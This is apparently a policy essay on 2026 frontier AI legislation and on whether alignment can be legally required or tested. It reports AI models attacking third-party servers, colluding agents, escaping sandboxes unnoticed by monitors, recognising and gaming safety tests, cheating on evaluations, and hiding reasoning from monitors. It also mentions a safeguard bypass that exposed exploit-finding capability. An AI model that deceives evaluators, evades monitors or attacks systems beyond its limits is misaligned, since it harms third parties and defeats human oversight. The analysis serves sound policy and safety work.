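The clearest example came within two weeks, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time and had to suspend access for everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).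 The department lifted the controls later that month.

The government took two leading models off the market, although no statute gave it a general power to do so. It was concerned with who could use the models and for what. An export control would not address a model that attacks other companies' servers while American engineers run it in an American data centre.

The government hasn't published the federal framework, so it is hard to tell whether it looks for anything else. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about it. The government then handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what the framework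 contained, and that the records had revealed it only "very partly". In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A developer may know which tests its model has to pass, but the public can't check whether those tests cover deception or resistance to control.

More recently, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). How much this helps with misalignment depends on what the auditors get to examine. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have found the agents' message board by reading a sample of the agents' reasoning, but would have missed it by inspecting only the security around the weights.

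### A power to shut models down

In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or stop a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

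Roll Call reports that loss of control is one of the emergencies that would justify a shutdown order. A company without a working kill switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored the order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

These duties require developers to reduce risk, not just disclose it, and they address misalignment indirectly. The government could order a shutdown without knowing why a model was out of control, but somebody would first have to notice the problem, which was the difficulty in July. A shutdown order also works only on machines that the developer controls. If a model had already copied itself elsewhere, or someone had stolen it, the developer could comply immediately and the other copy would still be running. Weight security helps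 a kill switch work by keeping all copies on machines the developer controls.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress has considered broader bills too. In June, representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By December there were three serious frontier AI bills, and Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

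The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows a lot from SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and includes a model evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights and how they decide whether to use a model internally.

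The July text of the FRONTIER Act differs from SB 53 in what developers have to report. Under SB 53, theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a court gave "loss of control" its ordinary meaning, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face because it lost control of its models, and nobody would have had to prove deception or an increase in catastrophic risk. The late-May episode might have qualified as well.

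The text also provides for two outside checks. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to find out whether it had followed its framework. "Large" means that, over the previous three years, the developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the framework was good enough. At least for these developers, this would close the loophole of promising very little.

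The verifiers would apply a standard that requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. In the earlier example of the dangerous valley, this standard would hold the developer to society's threshold, a 3% chance of catastrophe, instead of its own 20%. The standard works if someone can estimate the probability of catastrophe, but nobody has a reliable way to do so for misalignment.

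A verifier would have some reason to be careful, because it could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. This would not apply if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had called for independent monitors inside AI companies after researchers and developers lost control of "rogue collusive AI agents". According to Hashim and colleagues, his bill would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. A licence could depend on evidence about a model's goals, but if developers need one only for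 release, it would come too late to affect a prototype like OpenAI's.

The SAFE AI Act would reach further into the company. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Hashim and colleagues describe the main provisions of the draft:

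- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or external deployment.
- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require a specified level of human oversight.

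Testing models before internal deployment addresses much of the gap in scope that Kwon and Casper found, and resident evaluators would know about models that never reach the market. American nuclear regulators likewise keep inspectors on site. Daily changes to a model after the test would remain a problem, but resident evaluators are better placed to notice them than officials reading a quarterly summary.

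The liability provision comes closest to addressing misalignment itself, because it depends on whether anyone intended what the model did. Under it, Hugging Face would presumably have had a claim without proving carelessness. The power to require human oversight addresses misalignment less directly. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research, so that a misaligned model couldn't train its successor without people involved.

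*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They were also discussing a federal power to block releases, which companies could challenge in court. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, but they had not published any text as of mid-September. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A duty limited to those threats would cover the help a model could give a terrorist, but not harm the model might cause by acting on its own.

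### Which duties reach misalignment

The table gives the main duties in each measure and how it reaches misalignment, as of 5 December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duties to disclose | Main duties to reduce risk | Does it reach misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Report incidents within 72 hours | Secure weights, be able to shut down, avoid unreasonable risk | Directly in incident reports, otherwise indirectly |
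| California SB 53 | In force | Framework, incident reports, summaries of internal use | Follow own framework | Directly, mainly through disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As SB 53, plus registration | Follow own framework | Directly, mainly through disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Transparency and incident reports | Safety standards | Directly in some incident reports |
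| EU AI Act and code | In force; code voluntary | Model and incident reports | Mitigate systemic risk, secure the model | Directly |
| June 2026 executive order | In effect | Early access to models | Limits on release in practice | Unknown, framework unpublished |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Hand over code, data and weights on request | No release without compliance | Directly in evaluations |
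| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | — | Be able to shut down, obey orders | Indirectly |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Not passed, since revised | Framework, incident reports, audits | Follow framework; verifiers judge the largest developers' risk | Directly in incident reports, otherwise indirectly |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Outside verification | Get approval before release | Indirectly |
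| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Incident reports, access for evaluators | Meet government standards, limits on development | Directly through liability, otherwise indirectly |

Several provisions in these measures don't address misalignment. New York's registration rule identifies a company, not the goals its models pursue. The June export controls restricted customers. Requirements to protect model weights from theft don't address misalignment either, except for measures such as limits on outgoing data, which would also slow down an escaping model.

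Most provisions that directly address misalignment require developers to look for it, describe it or report it, but few require them to act on what they find. Under SB 53, a company could report that its model had deceived its staff and then keep using the model, as long as the company's own framework allowed it. The main exception among the rules in force is the European duty to mitigate, though it still lets the company choose how much risk to accept.

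None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is how long it would take to come into effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress enacted the bill on its first day, those measures would not start until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a "true automated AI researcher".

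## Whether a law could require alignment

No law in force directly requires developers to build aligned models. An enforceable duty to do so would need a standard that defines alignment, a test that shows whether a model meets it, and a consequence for developers whose models fail. Governments already have many consequences to choose from, including fines, damages and orders to take a product off the market, but they have much less to base the standard and the test on.

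### Whose intentions would count

Suppose a statute required every model to act as intended. A traveller then asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome. His employer doesn't allow flights before 8 a.m., the agent's developer has a deal with a different airline, and the cheapest airline's website forbids automated bookings. The agent can't satisfy all four parties.

If a law defined alignment by the developer's intentions, the developer could comply by steering the traveller to its partner. Defining it by the user's intentions would require models to help people like the consultant who built phone dossiers for Mali's security authorities. A legislature could use the public's values instead, but it would have to spell them out. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned policymakers not to expect companies to apply terms like "fairness" or "dangerous capabilities"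 uniformly without clear guidance.

When AISI (2026) investigated the July incident in its own hacking tests, it defined alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". The part about limits is more useful to a lawmaker because people can write limits down and check whether a model crossed them. But someone still has to choose the limits and set a numerical threshold for "reliably".

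*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the limits from existing law. Companies currently write the rules their models follow, mostly without public input, and the rules sometimes conflict. In a democracy, laws come from institutions that people can vote out or challenge in court, and judges have established methods for settling conflicts between rules.

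In the most direct version of this proposal, a model would obey the rules that bind a human doing the same job, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. An agent that trades shares wouldn't use inside information, and one that writes advertisements wouldn't make fraudulent claims. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a similar comparison with human crimes.

Law could also supply methods for alignment. OpenAI's guidance on how its models should apply a principle like "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. A court interpreting such a vague phrase would look at earlier cases and the purpose of the rule, and a model might learn to do the same. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, covers when an employee must ask for clarification and when he may delegate work. A rule like that might have helped in July, when one of OpenAI's agents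 mistook another agent's "GO" for permission.

A legislature that adopted this standard wouldn't have to choose a moral theory, and the standard would change whenever the law did. But the legislature would have to decide which country's or state's law a model should follow. Suppose an agent records a phone call between its user in Virginia and someone in California. Virginia lets either party record a call, while California generally requires everyone's consent. Kolt and colleagues say the choice of law could depend on where the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected are located, but they don't pick one. The legislature would also have to say what counts as intent in a model, a question the attack on Hugging Face didn't settle.

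A misaligned model may also stay within the law. A model that deliberately did poor safety research for its developer might commit no crime. A law-abiding model could also help with mass surveillance in a country where it is legal. Kolt and colleagues base their case on the legitimacy of democratic institutions and describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches should build on.

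A law might add a duty of loyalty like the one a trustee owes. An agent would have to act in its user's best interests while avoiding wrongdoing, so it couldn't send the traveller to an airline just because the developer has a deal with it. In August 2026 Stanford HAI published a brief calling for the companies that develop and deploy agents to be placed under such a duty.

### Alignment without proof

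Once lawmakers agree on a standard, a regulator still has to find out whether a model meets it. Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, treats this "assurance problem" as separate from alignment and potentially much harder. When a company calls its model aligned, he says, it means that the model seems to the company to be aligned. He believes developers cannot strongly justify such claims.

A regulator can act only on evidence, so a law requiring alignment would in practice require developers to provide evidence of it. A developer with a misaligned model that passed the official test would comply and could advertise its compliance, while one with an aligned model would break the law if it couldn't prove the model was aligned.

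To prove that a model is aligned, researchers would also have to show that it will never do certain things, such as sabotage its developer's work, even in situations nobody thought to test. Proving a capability is easier, because a few solved equations are enough to show that a model can solve equations of that type. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the difficulty of proving alignment an evidence-of-absence problem.

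The arithmetic that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied to simulated runs also shows the limits of official tests. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of a regulator's independent tests. If the model fails each task with probability p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.0003. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. If a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, the regulator hasn't ruled out 3,000 failures a day.

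That might be acceptable if a failure means a rude email, but not if it means deleting a hospital's records. Navaie mentions that aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a model meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the model, or 34 years for 10,000 copies. Aircraft engineers can also analyse parts whose failure rates they know, but nobody has comparable data on how models fail, so Navaie uses the figure only as an analogy.

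The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would raise the upper bound to about 3%. AISI has acknowledged that its alignment tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, only about 1,000 of the tests measure how it behaves in use, and the upper bound is ten times higher, at 3,000 failures per million tasks. If it recognises every test, it could pass them all and still have any failure rate in use.

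Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because people could ask it to do a practically unlimited range of things. Navaie proposes the more modest goal of making researchers document their safety claims well enough for outsiders to check them. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample, and by Navaie's calculation the true share could be as high as 27.8%, but even then most papers would cite no such check.

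### Models that suspect a test

There is growing evidence that models don't always behave in tests as they do in use. AISI reported in December that some models suspect they are being tested, and that some sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone seems to be watching. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes alignment as unsolved and says developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

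A test can still be useful when a model suspects it is being tested, since the model might behave as it would have anyway. It's therefore important to find out how much its behaviour changes, and in which direction.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

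In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

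These results may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed that there was a test and also gave a clue to what it measured. If a model's behaviour depends on what it infers about a test's purpose, the test may make the model look better or worse than it is, and a regulator won't know which without also observing the model in use.

Developers' own reports don't settle this either. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether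 newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. An official enforcing an alignment law would have to decide which explanation was correct.

Chinese models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level.

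One response is to treat failures as more informative than passes. AISI's researchers reran simulated versions of the July test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, though Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to treat the failure rate in a test as the failure rate in use.

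Europe's code of practice already partly accounts for this. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, points out that the code requires developers to test in ways that minimise deception by the model, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a regulator that could tolerate 300 failures per million tasks might demand evidence of fewer than 30. But this tenfold margin would be too small for a model that recognised 99% of its tests.

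Another response is to rely less on tests and watch models while people use them, but this too is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, say that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor often reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

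AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

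O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI people can't scrutinise undermines legal accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. A law could more easily require that AI be open to scrutiny than that it be aligned, because a regulator can measure how hard a problem a model can solve without visible reasoning, or how often a monitor catches it in a staged escape, without knowing the model's goals.

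### Failures that people can measure

Some parts of alignment can also be measured, and the results there are more encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced ten such failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, flattery, inventing facts, revealing private information and obeying instructions planted in a document.

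Five agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training had closed. If a model resisted 60% of attempts to trick it before training and 90% afterwards, the training had closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests for each failure so that the total score was zero if any one of them did not improve. They disqualified methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

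For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on the hidden test. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts.

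The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a specific failure cheaply once they can measure it. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run. Developers could therefore comply with a duty to reduce such failures, and a victim suing for negligence might now be able to name a precaution the developer skipped.

Measurable failures are easier to regulate than goals because a rule can name a behaviour and a limit. A law might say that a model may obey no more than 2% of the instructions planted in web pages it reads. The developer and the regulator could run the same tests and get similar numbers, and a court could compare those numbers with the limit. Nobody can observe a goal this way, and different goals can produce identical behaviour. Every run by the maze-solving system fitted both "find the exit" and "go to the bottom right corner" until the exit moved. It also isn't clear what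 it would mean for a model's goal to be 98% correct.

A measurable rule has its own problems. Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with models' general abilities, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after a short period of training, and by forbidding the agents to copy behaviour from stronger models.

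People or their AI systems may also cheat on the tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in every one of the institute's capability tests, and such cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by luck, and others built training data to imitate the test. A company facing a fine would have similar temptations, so a regulator would need hidden tests and a limit on retries.

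Suppressing one failure can also cause another. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, found that an OpenAI model meant to flatter users less had also become more pessimistic about financial markets. A rule that limits ten failures might miss an eleventh that developers caused while meeting those limits. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools for measuring AI safety. These would help, but they would still measure behaviour.

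Chen and colleagues caution that their result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole. Having AI agents do the research may even make matters worse for the parts of alignment that people can't easily measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the agents' research could look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving people wrongly confident that they had aligned the next model.

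Developers currently address this remainder with arguments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the way it trained the models in question and its alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A law could require an argument like this and fund outsiders to challenge it, which is close to what Navaie recommends. But such a law would require a good argument for alignment, which the developer of a misaligned model might also be able to write.

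### What to regulate instead

Dhar and Sedoc think it is practically impossible to require hard guarantees from the technology, so governments should regulate how people use it. They base this on a system they built to value companies in the style of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same answer if he values a company twice in a day without new information. Their system's answers vary, with about two-thirds falling within 7% of the average. They want operators and regulators to decide how much variation is acceptable for each use, allowing less in finance or mental health than in designing a house. They expect AI companies to set up compliance departments, as banks did after regulators fined them.

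This lets a regulator check a valuation tool without knowing anything about its goals. But an agent can be consistent without being aligned, for example if it always steers travellers to its developer's partner airline. Rules on use also do little about a model that its developer is still testing. Dhar and Sedoc say that AI companies currently have no regulations to comply with, which overlooks both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

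In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) start from the summer's testing incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research and testing. An inspector would not need proof that a model is aligned to check whether a company had isolated its test machines and whether anyone was watching the monitors.

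MacCarthy and Beier acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful misaligned model might escape even the best available sandbox. Good protocols would prevent careless accidents, but they would offer less protection as models improved, unless they also specified when companies should stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies slow the growth of capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', and he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective method because it would also cover companies unwilling to take part. The draft SAFE AI Act would give a federal centre some power of this kind.

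MacCarthy and Beier describe the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company gets 4 points if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. Whatever its rival does, each company gains by racing, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. With a 2-point penalty for racing, a company that raced would get 2 points if its rival slowed down and −1 if its rival raced, compared with 3 and 0 for slowing down, so both would slow down.

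A law can impose that penalty on the companies it covers. If the rival is abroad and not covered, it keeps racing, while the company at home slows down and gets 0 points, less than it would have had without the law. Pacing therefore works much better with international agreement, or when the companies under the law have a long lead.

Pacing also brings back the problem of assurance, because someone has to decide when safeguards have caught up. The slowdown might never end if the law required proof of alignment, but companies might not slow down if they could judge their own safeguards. A workable rule would probably have to use something measurable, such as how often monitors catch staged escape attempts, even though passing wouldn't prove that the model's goals were right.

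In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) rejects the whole approach. He sees no evidence that AI will destroy humanity, or that state control would be the right response if it might. He notes that apocalyptic predictions about new technologies have all been wrong so far, and thinks history shows that governments are likely to be the worst custodians of powerful tools for publishing and analysing information. In his view, American law generally protects writing software as free expression unless the author intends a crime. He compares Amodei's evaluators to the organisations that, according to a congressional committee, pressed social media companies to silence political speech. He adds that Anthropic is free to slow down on its own.

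Byrne's concern about speech applies more strongly to rules on what a model may say, such as a requirement that it share certain values, than to rules on what an agent may do to other people's computers. He is right that no evidence shows that extinction will happen, but past predictions are a poor guide because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Considerable evidence also supports the narrower claim that developers can't reliably control the models they are testing, which is enough to justify rules on testing.

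Byrne and Navaie disagree mainly about who should have to prove their case. Navaie wants researchers to treat every safety claim as false until it has survived serious attempts to refute it, while Byrne wants people who propose controls to show first that the danger is real. The companies currently hold most of the evidence that could settle this, and the evaluators Byrne objects to would collect much of the evidence he says is missing. In 2023 Stanford HAI was sceptical of licensing but favoured incident reports and outside audits, because these would let the government learn about the risks without drastically increasing its own capacity.
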